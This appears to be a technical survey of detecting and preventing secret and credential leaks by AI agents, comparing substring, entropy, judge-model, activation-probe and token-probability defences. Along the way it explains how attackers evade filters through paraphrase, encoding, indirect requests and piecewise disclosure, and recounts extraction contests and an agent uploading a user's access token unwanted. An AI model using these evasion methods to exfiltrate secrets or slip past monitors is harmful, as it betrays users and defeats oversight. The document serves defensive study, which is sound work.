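The simplest test checks whether the text contains the exact substring `BlueTeapot42`. It's fast and easy to audit, but it misses "blueteapot42" and "BlueTeapot 42", either of which would be enough for a colleague to log in.

Normalising removes such differences before comparing. Maldonado Romero (2026), in *PrivDrift*, a benchmark of whether models repeat secrets from earlier in a conversation, defines the test as

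leak(*R*, *S*) = 1 if *φ*(*S*) ⊂ *φ*(*R*), and 0 otherwise

where *R* is the model's reply, *S* is the secret, *φ* is the normalising function and ⊂ here means "appears inside". For a secret made of digits, *φ* deletes everything except digits from both texts, so the phone number 555-0142 matches "555 0142". For other secrets, it evens out case and spacing but keeps meaningful punctuation.

Normalising can create matches that weren't in the text. If the secret is the PIN 4172, the harmless sentence "aisle 41 has 72 boxes" becomes 4172 and counts as a leak. Such an accidental match is very unlikely with a 16-digit card number, so the method suits long secrets better than short ones.

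A regular expression describes a set of strings by their form. `[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{4}` matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits, the format of US Social Security numbers. It also matches a part number with the same format. A stricter expression causes fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss real matches. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) varied only the character after a credential, and one widely used scanner failed to detect the credential for eight of sixteen characters that commonly appear there in real code.

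For secrets without a known format, some tools measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character *i*. A string of identical characters scores 0 bits per character, and one with eight different characters scores 3. A long key generated by a machine scores high, and most ordinary text scores lower.

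Entropy works poorly on short strings and on passwords that people choose. `BlueTeapot42` scores 3.42 bits, but the English word "copyrightable" scores 3.70 because none of its letters repeats. *AssetHarvester* (2024) found low-scoring secrets that protected real databases, and tools that filter by entropy reject such secrets. False positives are also common. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed by web applications, reports that encoded images, scrambled library code and file names containing hashes all score high without being secret.

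That study's remedy is to check the field key as well as the value. A random-looking string under a key called `clientSecret` is much more likely to be a credential than the same string on its own. The key is only part of the evidence, so a misleading name does less harm.

*TENET* (2026), a scanner for small applications that run inside Telegram, adjusts its entropy threshold to the kind of secret. For random types such as session tokens, the threshold kept 98% of real secrets and rejected 91% of lookalikes. For PIN codes and other structured secrets, TENET sets the threshold at or near zero and relies on pattern matching. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same 200 labelled entries they used to measure these rates, so the rates are probably somewhat too high.

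### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a rule separates violations from harmless cases:

precision = violations blocked ÷ everything blocked

recall = violations blocked ÷ all violations

Low precision means many false positives, and low recall means many false negatives. Suppose the shop's agent writes 200 chat posts, 10 of which disclose the database password, and the operator tests two rules on them.

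| Rule | Leaks blocked | Leaks missed | Harmless posts blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic word "password" | 6 | 4 | 18 | 6/24 = 25% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Registered password, normalised | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9/9 = 100% | 9/10 = 90% |

The leak that the second rule misses might be a post that gives only half of the password. If that post also contains the word "password", blocking every post that either rule flags would stop all ten leaks. This would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 10/28, or 36%. Whether to use both rules depends on how much harm a leak does and how many blocked posts the staff will tolerate before they turn the rule off.

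Precision also depends on how rare violations are. TENET's test set was half secrets and half harmless strings. If only one candidate in a hundred were a real secret, the same rule would still flag 98% of the secrets and dismiss 91% of the harmless strings, but about nine in ten of the strings it flagged would be harmless.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) met this problem on a large scale in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched about 10 million websites for strings shaped like the keys of 14 services, then checked with each service whether the keys worked. Of roughly 2 million candidates, only 1,748 (0.09%) were live. The rate varied widely by service. Telegram's format is so distinctive that 85% of its 219 candidates worked. Only 119 of GitHub's 1.9 million did, because the GitHub pattern accepted any string of 40 hexadecimal characters, and such strings are common on websites. About 21%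 of candidates were live across the twelve services other than GitHub and Cloudflare, the two with the most candidates.

These percentages understate how well the patterns detect keys, because the check tested only whether a key still worked. Many rejected candidates for services such as Stripe and OpenAI were well-formed keys that their owners had already cancelled. A rule against disclosing keys would have correctly flagged them while they were valid.

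Even a correct match can make a task fail, because the agent may need what the rule removes. Xia and Park gave four models 200 synthetic tasks. The models completed 93.5% to 100% of them with the original text, but each completed only 2.5% when generic labels replaced private paths and secrets. Their system, SlotGuard, keeps the useful part of a path, such as the file extension, and replaces each credential with a fake one in the same format. It restores the real values only when a tool runs on the user's own machine. With these substitutes, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks.

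In a separate test with 852 planted credentials, a method that replaced each match with a typed label still exposed 23.5% of them, namely all 200 that appeared in pieces. SlotGuard exposed none, because it also keeps a record linking related fragments across the session. The researchers wrote the test data themselves, so the result shows a weakness of matching one string at a time, but doesn't measure how often secrets appear in pieces in practice.

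### What normalised matching misses

PrivDrift gives a better idea of how often normalised matching fails when nobody is trying to defeat it. Each of its 1,000 conversations begins with a user disclosing an invented phone number, email address, Social Security number or credit card number. Up to six exchanges on other topics follow before the model is asked for the secret. Maldonado Romero tested each conversation with a plain request, one that gave a reason and one that applied pressure, and counted the conversation as a leak if any reply disclosed the secret.

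The matching formula checked every reply. When it found no match, a second model judged whether the reply revealed the secret or a substantial part of it.

| Model tested | Leaks found by matching | Leaks found by matching and judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 53.5% | 54.6% |

The judge never saw the replies that matching had flagged, so it could only add leaks. It added at most 11 conversations in 1,000. If all its additions were real leaks, matching alone had found about 98% or more of the total. But Maldonado Romero reports no systematic comparison of the judge with human readers, so some of the additions may be mistakes.

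The figures for single replies limit how large that error could be. For DeepSeek-R1, the judge added about 28 of the 2,235 replies it read, so even if all of those were mistakes, it wrongly flagged less than 1.3% of what it read. The figures don't include leaks that both methods missed.

The good result for matching depends on the kinds of secret tested. Email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and card numbers all have a fixed format, and the requests asked for the value itself, so a model that complied had little reason to paraphrase it. The models also disclosed few Social Security and card numbers, so the result rests mostly on email addresses and phone numbers. It does not cover deliberate evasion.

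Matching did far worse on El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah's *AgentLeak* (2026), where the protected data also include facts that an agent can state in many ways, such as a patient's diagnosis. On 1,000 labelled passages, a search for planted markers and known formats had 99% precision but only 18% recall. A model acting as judge reached 94% precision and 93% recall, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the harmless passages. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because PrivDrift's search looked for every protected value and AgentLeak's did not. Still, an operator can expect matching to protect a phone number much better than a medical history.

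### Keywords as a first sieve

Searching for keywords takes little compute, so it can be used to select what to examine more closely, even if it is too crude for choosing what to block. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used keyword search this way in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. Agent skills are packages of written instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The researchers sampled 17,022 of them from a public marketplace and narrowed them down in stages.

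| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Keyword in the description or the code | 8,679 |
| Further filters on sentences and code | 3,156 |
| Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox | 1,427 |
| Leak confirmed by reviewers | 520 |

The keywords included generic names such as "token" and "secret" and the prefixes of particular providers' keys. In descriptions, the next filters usually required a credential word to appear within three sentences of a verb such as "send" or "log". In code, they required the credential to go into a function that transmits, logs or saves data. The researchers then ran the remaining skills with fake credentials, both normally and with hostile content in the material the skill processed. Finally, three reviewers compared each suspicious skill's behaviour with its stated purpose.

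The keyword search let the team set aside 49% of the sample before the more demanding work began. A keyword alone was not enough to identify a leak, since only 6% of the skills with one ended up as confirmed leaks. Context made the largest difference in the descriptions, where the filters kept 309 of 4,127 flagged skills. Many descriptions mention credentials without leaking them, for example to tell users that they need an API key.

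The 6% may understate the keywords' precision, because the later filters may have thrown out real leaks, and the code analysis is known to lose track of a credential that a program first copies into another variable. The 16% figure (520 confirmed cases among 3,156 candidates) reflects the keywords and the context filters together. Nobody tested the 8,343 skills without a keyword, so the keywords' recall is unknown. Running a few hundred of those skills in the sandbox would have provided an estimate. Because the word list mixed topic words with key formats, the results also don't show which of the two was useful.

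In the last stage, reviewers cleared 907 of the 1,427 suspicious skills because the skills sent a credential where it was supposed to go, such as to the service that had issued it. A term rule that blocks a secret wherever it appears would stop those skills from logging in, even with better matching. The rule also has to check the destination, so it has to combine the term with a tool call and its arguments.

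Most of the unintentional leaks came from debugging messages. In 352 of the 437 skills with such leaks, the code exposed sensitive values in its output, which the harness then added to the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed its login tokens as structured data under the keys `access_token` and `refresh_token`. A harness that parsed this output could have removed both values by field key before the model received them.

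## Why matching words misses paraphrase, encoding and indirect requests

Term rules work best on unchanged text, such as the login tokens that the skill printed. A search for a token finds that kind of accidental leak. But the operator of the online shop cares about what a reader can learn from a chat post, whatever characters it contains. If the post gives the same information in another form, the search can miss it even when the code works as intended.

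### The argument and its premises

The argument against relying on term rules has four premises:

1. The rule forbids conveying certain information.
2. A term check tests whether a text contains a string from a finite list.
3. The same information has very many expressions.
4. A capable model can produce those expressions, and the recipient can understand them.

If all four hold, no finite list of terms picks out exactly the texts that break the rule.

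Premise 1 is true of most rules about secrets, but not of every rule. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates semantic rules, which restrict what a text means, from syntactic rules, which restrict the text itself. A ban on a fixed set of slurs is syntactic because the list of terms is the whole rule, so a correct comparison against the list makes no mistakes. "Never expose the database password" is semantic because someone who works out the password from a hint can log in as easily as someone who copies it.

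Premise 2 is true by definition, but a check can do a good deal to a text before it compares. It can normalise the text, as the previous section described, and it can also decode it. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, give a general form for such a check:

leak(*y*) = 1 if *R*(*y*) ∈ *K*, and 0 otherwise

Here *y* is the model's output, *R* is a fixed decoding program, *K* is the set of protected content and ∈ means "belongs to". In the paper's experiments, the check removes everything except letters and digits, then searches for the complete 16-character secret. It then decodes suitable pieces of the text once and searches again.

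Decoding text before matching catches some of what word matching misses, and an operator should use it for the encodings that turn up in ordinary work. It doesn't help with paraphrase, which contains nothing to decode. Feng and Stiller also point out that the check covers only the forms its decoder can recover, and the operator has to choose the decoder before the model writes anything. The number of combinations grows quickly too. Ten decoders, applied in sequences of up to three with repeats allowed, give 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sequences to try on every piece of text, and with a short secret each one is another chance of an accidental match.

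Premise 3 is worded "very many" rather than "infinitely many" because replies have a maximum length, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. It would be impractically long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different replies of only ten tokens. Even the complete list would fail, because it has to treat a string the same way in every context, and a string can be harmless in one and a violation in another. For example, "yes" is harmless as an answer to a question about opening hours, but it discloses the password if the user has just guessed it correctly.

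Some secrets can also be worded naturally in more ways than others. A doctor can describe a diagnosis in dozens of ways without trying to hide it. A random key has no synonyms, so someone or something has to change its form to get it past a word filter.

Premise 4 is about a model's ability, not how often the model uses it. The plain requests in Maldonado Romero's tests did little to prompt the models to disguise a secret, and a comparison that allowed a few characters to differ found few more leaks. For DeepSeek-R1, this comparison raised the share of flagged replies from 25.5% to 26.4%.

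So no list anyone could write is equivalent to a rule about information. Lists can still stop most accidental leaks of a password or a phone number, but an operator can't assume they will stop most deliberate attempts to get around them.

### Paraphrase, encoding, indirect requests and disclosure in parts

A word filter can fail in at least four different ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

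| Failure | What changes | Rules most exposed | What better matching can still catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of a fact or a question | Topic words, and facts such as a diagnosis | Synonyms that somebody thought to list |
| Encoding | The form of the secret, in a way the recipient can reverse | Registered secrets and key formats | Forms for which the check has a decoder |
| Indirect request | The question, which never names the secret | Topic words in the user's message | Replies that still contain the secret |
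| Disclosure in parts | The amount that each reply gives away | Any rule that tests one reply at a time | Literal pieces that the check stores and joins |

Paraphrase avoids the listed word but keeps the meaning. A translation counts as a paraphrase here, and so, roughly, does a misspelling, which Glukhov and colleagues give as a reason why simple word filters fail. The problem is worst when the secret is a fact. For AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues built separate detectors for copied and reworded data because no single method handled both. A random password is hard to paraphrase, but a whole conversation about it can be reworded to get past a rule that looks for the word "password".

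Encoding changes a secret's text, but a recipient who knows the encoding can recover the original. A word-matching checker may miss the secret if it doesn't decode the text first. Software routinely converts values between formats, so an agent can leak an encoded credential during legitimate work, with no attacker involved.

An indirect request asks for something other than the secret, but a proper answer to it contains the secret or depends on it. (Indirect prompt injection is different, because "indirect" there describes where an instruction comes from.) The user's message never mentions the secret, so a rule that scans the message finds nothing. Scanning the reply still works if the reply contains the secret, but fails if the reply only lets a reader work it out.

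Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs from a model's outputs on an unrelated task, even though the outputs contained no copy or near-copy of the PINs (*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, 2026). They did this in a laboratory setting with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

An agent can disclose a secret in parts, over several replies that each reveal too little for a filter to match. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit. Fourteen such answers can therefore be enough to reveal the PIN, and none of them has to contain a digit. A harness that keeps a record of the session can join literal fragments, as SlotGuard did with credentials that arrived in pieces. Joining the parts is much harder if they arrive in separate sessions, or if each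 part is also encoded or reworded.

### What the impossibility results assume

Glukhov and colleagues argue that any filter that judges meaning has limits, however sophisticated it is, so their results apply to more than word lists. They present two theoretical results and a general kind of attack, each of which depends on conditions that matter in practice.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever accepts a particular input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Agents often write and run programs, and an operator may want to forbid code that sends the password anywhere. By this theorem, no checker can read arbitrary code and always determine correctly whether it does that.

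Rice's theorem describes idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it "does not technically apply" to real computers. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. A checker can still decide the easy programs and refuse the rest, much as Claude Code asks the user about a shell command it can't parse. In the revised version, *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) say the result shows that judging any text by its meaning is undecidable. That is too broad, because the proof covers descriptions of programs, not prose.

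The second result concerns text of limited length, so it doesn't need an idealised machine. It rests on two conditions:

- **Ability.** When a user tells the model to apply a transformation *g* to its answer *x*, the model can output *g*(*x*) instead of *x*.
- **Invariance.** If *x* is forbidden, then *g*(*x*) is forbidden too for any user who can reverse *g*.

Under these conditions, if the filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse, the set *P* of permitted outputs must be either empty or everything:

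*P* ∈ {∅, Σⁿ}

where ∅ is the empty set and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to the maximum length *n*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the filter permits some text *x* and forbids another text *y*. Some reversible transformation turns *y* into *x*, and the user could have told the model to apply it. So *x* might be an encoding of *y* that the user can decode. By invariance, the filter must then forbid *x*, which contradicts the assumption that it permits *x*.

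The theorem assumes that a filter must block anything that might conceivably encode something forbidden, even a weather report. Its conclusion therefore doesn't apply to an operator who can accept a small risk. The proof also uses a transformation chosen to fit *y*, and anyone who can specify how to turn a particular forbidden text into a particular harmless one already has the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a transformation that works without prior knowledge of that text. The output of such a transformation will often look odd, which can help a filter detect it, but logs and code contain many harmless strings that look just as odd.

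Models can now meet the ability condition more easily. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues wrote that models without tools such as a code interpreter might not meet it, because they often made arithmetic mistakes. A year later, Glukhov and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could already encrypt its answers fairly well without tools. Most agents now have an interpreter anyway.

For an agent, perhaps the theorem's most important limit is that it covers filters with access only to the output. A harness also has access to the user's message and the rest of the context, so it may be able to detect the request for a transformation. The strict result then no longer applies. Glukhov and colleagues argue that such a filter still faces the problem with programs and an attack they call mosaic prompting.

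In a mosaic attack, the user obtains harmless pieces in separate conversations and puts them together outside. If *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ are the permitted pieces and *S* is the way to combine them, the forbidden whole is

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

A filter that examines each piece separately has no access to *S* or to the other conversations. Splitting a secret this way works only if the user knows *S*, meaning how to arrange the pieces. This is a serious restriction, because if the pieces are single letters, knowing how to arrange them amounts to knowing the secret already. In the worst case, though, the model arranges the pieces, and it can then convey anything, one bit at a time, with two different permitted replies.

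A program can always check whether a text contains a given string, and Glukhov and colleagues count that as the advantage of syntactic rules. But a text can pass every such check and still convey the secret.

They propose a much stricter syntactic rule, an allowlist for whole replies. The operator approves a small set of templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for details such as a name or a date, and the system sends nothing else. An encoded secret is very unlikely to match one of the templates, and a person can inspect every template in advance. The online shop could send order notifications this way, but templates would hardly work for a technical assistant that has to explain why a sales report was empty. The slots need their own checks because their contents are also text, and the choice between two templates can still convey one bit of information.

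The 2023 version of the paper recommends treating censorship as a security problem rather than a machine learning problem. The 2024 version recommends that researchers reconsider what filters are for and assess how severe a breach would be. This seems more useful to an operator deciding what to let a filter guard.

### The SaTML contest

Researchers tested combined defences on a large scale in early 2024, at a contest attached to SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The organisers describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024). Teams first built defences to protect a secret, a random six-character string in the model's system prompt, and then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defences.

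A defence could include extra instructions in the prompt, a filter written in Python and a filter that used a model. Both filters could change the reply before the attacker received it. To rule out defences that refused everything, the organisers tested whether the protected model could still answer ordinary questions. Teams submitted 72 defences, and 44 were accepted.

The winning filters removed more than exact matches of the secret. One removed versions with altered capitals or missing characters. Another also removed several standard encodings. All three winning teams put decoys in the prompt, so an attacker who extracted a secret couldn't be sure it was the real one.

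Attackers broke every defence at least once, extracting the secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats, or 4%. That figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, because it counts each attempt separately and a determined attacker makes many. The dataset also records which teams attacked which defences. In 610 of the 1,186 pairings, about 51%, the team extracted the secret at least once. The second figure is more relevant to an operator facing a persistent attacker, although the easier defences raise it.

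Attacks succeeded in about 3% of chats with a single message from the attacker, compared with about 10% of those with four or more. This may be partly because attackers kept going when a chat looked promising. Still, a test that sends one message per conversation would have missed many of the successful attacks.

The filters sometimes helped the attackers. Some filters behaved differently when the real secret appeared, and some teams used this to confirm a guess without using up a scored attempt. The most successful attackers worked out how a defence operated from its reactions.

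Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that "Filtering is likely to be evaded", and point out that the defenders had an unusually easy job because they knew exactly which short string to protect. A company that wants to keep one customer's data from another can't list everything in advance. The contest was harder for defenders than real life in one respect, because they couldn't change their defences once the attacks began, whereas an operator can read the logs and adapt. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, both long out of date, and the contest only tested whether attackers could extract one kind of secret.

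### The Gandalf trial

The security company Lakera runs a public game, Gandalf, in which players try to get a password out of a model. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of the game that Lakera ran as a randomised trial from October 1 to November 7, 2024. The trial collected 279,675 prompts. A prompt counted as a success when the player typed in the right password, so nobody had to judge whether a reply had revealed it.

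Each player received one of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot limited to one topic. Players first met a model with no defence, then one with a short instruction to keep the password secret. Those who got past both faced three stronger defences in random order:

- **Substring check.** In the general chatbot, this blocked a reply that contained the password and a user message that contained "password" or "secret". It ignored capitals but did no other normalising. The short instruction stayed in place.
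- **Model check.** A second call to the same model judged whether the player had extracted the password. The short instruction stayed in place here too.
- **Long prompt.** Detailed instructions replaced the short one.

The last level combined all three. The table shows the range of results across the three models for the general chatbot. "Ordinary" prompts are 1,000 requests from a public dataset, and "borderline" prompts are 60 harmless requests that the researchers wrote to set off the defences.

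| Defence | Sessions in which the attacker failed | Ordinary prompts wrongly blocked | Borderline prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction only | 20–38% | 0–3.2% | 0–6.0% |
| Substring check | 43–66% | 2.4–8.7% | 23.7–28.0% |
| Model check | 15–56% | 0.3–6.5% | 1.7–14.0% |
| Long prompt | 82–93% | 0.1–5.6% | 3.5–20.0% |

Pfister and colleagues warn against using the first column to rank prompts above the other defences, because they put more work into the long prompt than into the model check, and such comparisons depend heavily on how each defence is built. A better substring check would have normalised its input. The first row also isn't comparable with the others, since everyone who reached the stronger defences had already beaten the short instruction. Some sessions failed only because the player gave up, which happened in about 10% of sessions even with no defence.

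The problems for ordinary users are more informative about term rules. The researchers attribute most of the substring check's errors to its crude block on user messages. This is the weakness of topic words again, and the check's search for the password itself contributed little to the errors.

The substring check did well at catching the password when it appeared word for word. The passwords were ordinary English words, and the models sometimes used them in answers to unrelated questions. With the long prompt, GPT-4 did so in 5.0% of its replies to harmless requests, compared with 1.8% with no defence. None of these replies got through the substring check, since it blocks every reply containing the word. Adding sentences to the prompt also made the model's answers shorter and changed their content, even when the model didn't refuse.

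The defences also failed on different attacks. Pfister and colleagues sent the last prompt of each session to all three stronger defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three, though one or two of the defences stopped many of the others. The last prompt is often the one that worked, so the sample leans towards difficult attacks. The small overlap is a good reason to combine a word check with something else. Of the players who reached the level with the combined defence, between 2.9% and 6.4% beat it, depending on the application. But the combined defence also wrongly blocked 26% to 42% of borderline requests.

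The researchers also simulated a rule that ends a session once the combined defence has flagged three messages. It stopped 75% of the attacks that had passed every single defence, because the combined defence had usually flagged the attacker's earlier attempts. The rule would also end the sessions of legitimate users who ask several borderline questions.

All of these models are at least two years old, and training has since made models much harder to mislead, so the success rates are weak evidence about a current agent. The term check's limits still apply, because a substring comparison can recognise only the same strings whichever model wrote the text. Newer models are also better at rewording and transforming text when they do comply.

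### Text detectors and activation probes in 2026

A more recent comparison, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), looks inside the model as well as at its output. It tests detectors on attempts to make an agent reveal credentials. Its main results come from a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 2.5.

The comparison covered five detectors, four of which read the model's output. A substring test looks for an exact string, and a fuzzy test tolerates small differences. An embedding test turns texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close those lists are. LlamaGuard is a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The fifth detector, a probe, reads activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the request, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes a word.

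The table reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Substring | 0.73 | 8% |
| Fuzzy matching | 0.80 | 11% |
| Embedding | 0.90 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard | 0.85 | 18% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 1.5% |

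A substring test normally returns only yes or no, so its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of harmless cases it lets through. An AUROC of 0.73 with 8% false positives then corresponds to catching about 54% of attacks. Fuzzy matching did better but raised more false alarms. The embedding test did better still, with about as many false alarms as the substring test, as one would expect if many of the attacks the substring test missed expressed the same meaning in different words.

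On a separate set of encoded and reworded attacks held out of the probe's training, the text detectors got worse under several of the changes, while the probe stayed stable. A plausible reason is that the probe measures whether the model is drawing on the credential, which happens before the model selects the wording or encoding.

The near-perfect score calls for more caution. Chauhan and Revankar knew where each credential was in the prompt and used that to choose where to measure, and they say the result does not guarantee performance in real deployments. They also say the probe separates harmless prompts from prompts that seek credentials. If the same labels were used to score the text detectors, an attack that the model refused would count as a miss for a detector that had nothing to find. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from OpenAI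 or Anthropic doesn't normally have. Adding the probe to the rest of their system raised the share of attacks detected from 71% to 94%, and the share of harmless cases flagged from 0.8% to 1.8%.

For their other experiment, they wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little of a secret. The substring test, which had no way to add up partial disclosures, detected none of the 50. LlamaGuard, judging each turn separately, detected 12%. A monitor that estimated how much each reply gave away and added up the estimates detected 90%, with no false blocks. It missed conversations in which the attempts came early and the session ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also start a new session to reset the total. The test set is small and the researchers wrote it themselves, so the 90% is a rough indication at best.

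None of these monitors checked the arguments of tool calls for credentials. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot, since many agents use credentials there.

Every figure of this kind also depends on which attacks the testers included. Feng and Stiller measured how much a limited test can miss. They trained models on invented secrets, then tested each model with all 4,096 combinations of a fixed set of phrasings. For 30 pairs of a model and a secret, at least one prompt revealed the secret. Four of those pairs had only one successful prompt, while the highest number for any pair was 722. A tester who tried 256 prompts at random would, on average, have found no leak in 41% of the 30 pairs.

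## Judging meaning, tracking data and withholding the secret

When an operator can't list every wording of a secret, three options are better than a longer list. A second model can read each text and judge what it discloses. The harness can track where data came from and restrict where it can go, whatever its form. Or the operator can arrange the work so that the agent never receives the secret.

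### A second model as judge

The judge can be either a general LLM with written instructions or a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples. It receives a proposed reply or tool call and returns a verdict, which the harness acts on. In the online shop, a judge could recognise a chat post that describes the database password without spelling it out. The AgentLeak tests showed that a judge helps most with facts that can be worded in many ways.

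Using a judge makes the check probabilistic again, and nobody can predict a judge's mistakes from its instructions. An attacker can also mislead the judge, because it has to read text that the attacker may have written. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attackers got past a combination of two trained defences every time, and past 12 other probabilistic defences about as easily. Most of those defences rely on a model's learned behaviour, as a judge does, though they guard against prompt injection and don't look for secrets.

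Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a judge of this kind for tool calls. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as a middle ground between asking the user about each action and asking about none. The company's log of past incidents includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, which the user had not wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August that the classifier would replace most permission prompts on several subscription plans. gu-log (2026) gives the error rates from Anthropic's own evaluation:

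| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of too much initiative | Violation missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Violation missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full pipeline interrupts users about twenty times less often than its first stage would, but it misses roughly three times as many violations. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. This trade-off may still suit everyday work, since users approve about 93% of permission requests anyway. It is poor protection for a password, because 57 of the 1,000 attempts to send data out would have succeeded.

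The rates also depend heavily on the test set. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The check missed 81% of the violations, partly because Claude Code doesn't send some file edits to the classifier.

### The PRISM benchmark

Judges and scanners usually work on finished text. This can be too late when several agents work in sequence, because each agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input. If agent *j* has a chance *p*ⱼ of repeating a secret in its context, and the agents' chances are independent, the chance that at least one repeats it is

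*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If three agents each have a 20% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This assumes the leaks are independent, which is probably too optimistic, since an agent that repeats the secret gives the next one another copy.

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. Four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, act as planner, researcher, coder and executor in a simulated company whose files contain 40 secrets. The 2,000 tasks cover 13 kinds of situation, from reviewing a configuration to outright manipulation, at three levels of pressure. Without a defence, 71.2% of the tasks ended with a secret in the final output. Pressure made little difference. The rate was 70.4% for tasks with little or no hostile intent and 73.5% for explicit attempts to extract credentials.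 In this set-up, then, most leaks came from agents passing everything along.

The researchers compared nine defences.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks with a leak | Leaked copies per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.2% | 11.52 |
| Presidio | Finds personal data | 65.8% | 3.01 |
| TruffleHog | Scans for key formats and randomness | 64.2% | 5.97 |
| Basic guardrail | Applies fixed patterns | 63.1% | 3.36 |
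| Model judge | Reads the finished output | 63.1% | 3.36 |
| Prompt instruction | Tells the agents not to disclose secrets | 49.3% | 7.58 |
| detect-secrets | Scans for credentials, mainly by randomness | 43.3% | 0.45 |
| Boosted trees | Classifies outputs with many small decision trees | 19.2% | 2.49 |
| Span tagger | Marks each token as secret or harmless | 15.0% | 0.15 |
| PRISM | Monitors the model as it writes | 0.0% | 0.00 |

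The same tool can look good in one of the last two columns and bad in the other. The scanner detect-secrets removed about 96% of the leaked copies but still left at least one in 43.3% of tasks. The boosted trees left a leak in only 19.2% of tasks, but they altered 62.1% of all outputs, compared with 0.4% for the span tagger.

### How PRISM works

PRISM uses the probabilities that a model computes before it writes each token. In ordinary prose, many next words are plausible, so the probabilities are spread out and their entropy is high. When a model copies a random key from its context, one continuation is nearly certain at each step, so the entropy falls. Tapwal and colleagues prove a bound on this. If the model gives the copied token a probability of at least *q*, then

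*H* ≤ *h*(*q*) + (1 − *q*) log(*V* − 1)

where *H* is the entropy, *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *h*(*q*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *q*. Reliable copying therefore always lowers the entropy.

Low entropy doesn't always mean a leak, because a model is also nearly certain of the next token in a stock phrase or a standard line of code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the leaking outputs in the training data had an average entropy of 0.094 and the clean ones 0.183, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. The two groups overlap too much for entropy alone to separate them.

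PRISM therefore combines 16 signals into a risk score between 0 and 1. It lets a token through if the score is below 0.30, masks it if the score is between 0.30 and 0.60, and stops the model's output above that. Training gave the largest weight to a test for text shaped like an identifier, ahead of two measures of how concentrated the probabilities are, and gave seven signals no weight. PRISM is thus partly a pattern rule, but the other evidence improves it. In separate tests on 200 tasks each, the text signals alone left a leak rate of 1.4%, and a version without the main pattern signals missed 4 of 26 leaking tasks.

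PRISM adds only about 5.5 milliseconds per task, but its full version needs the model's token probabilities, which a company that rents a commercial model may not get. The activation probe described earlier needs even deeper access to the model.

### How far to trust the zero

Tapwal and colleagues count a leak only when a complete secret appears verbatim in the final output, so a paraphrased or encoded secret doesn't count for any of the defences. This definition especially favours PRISM, because masking one token or stopping partway through a key counts as a success even if the reader receives most of the key.

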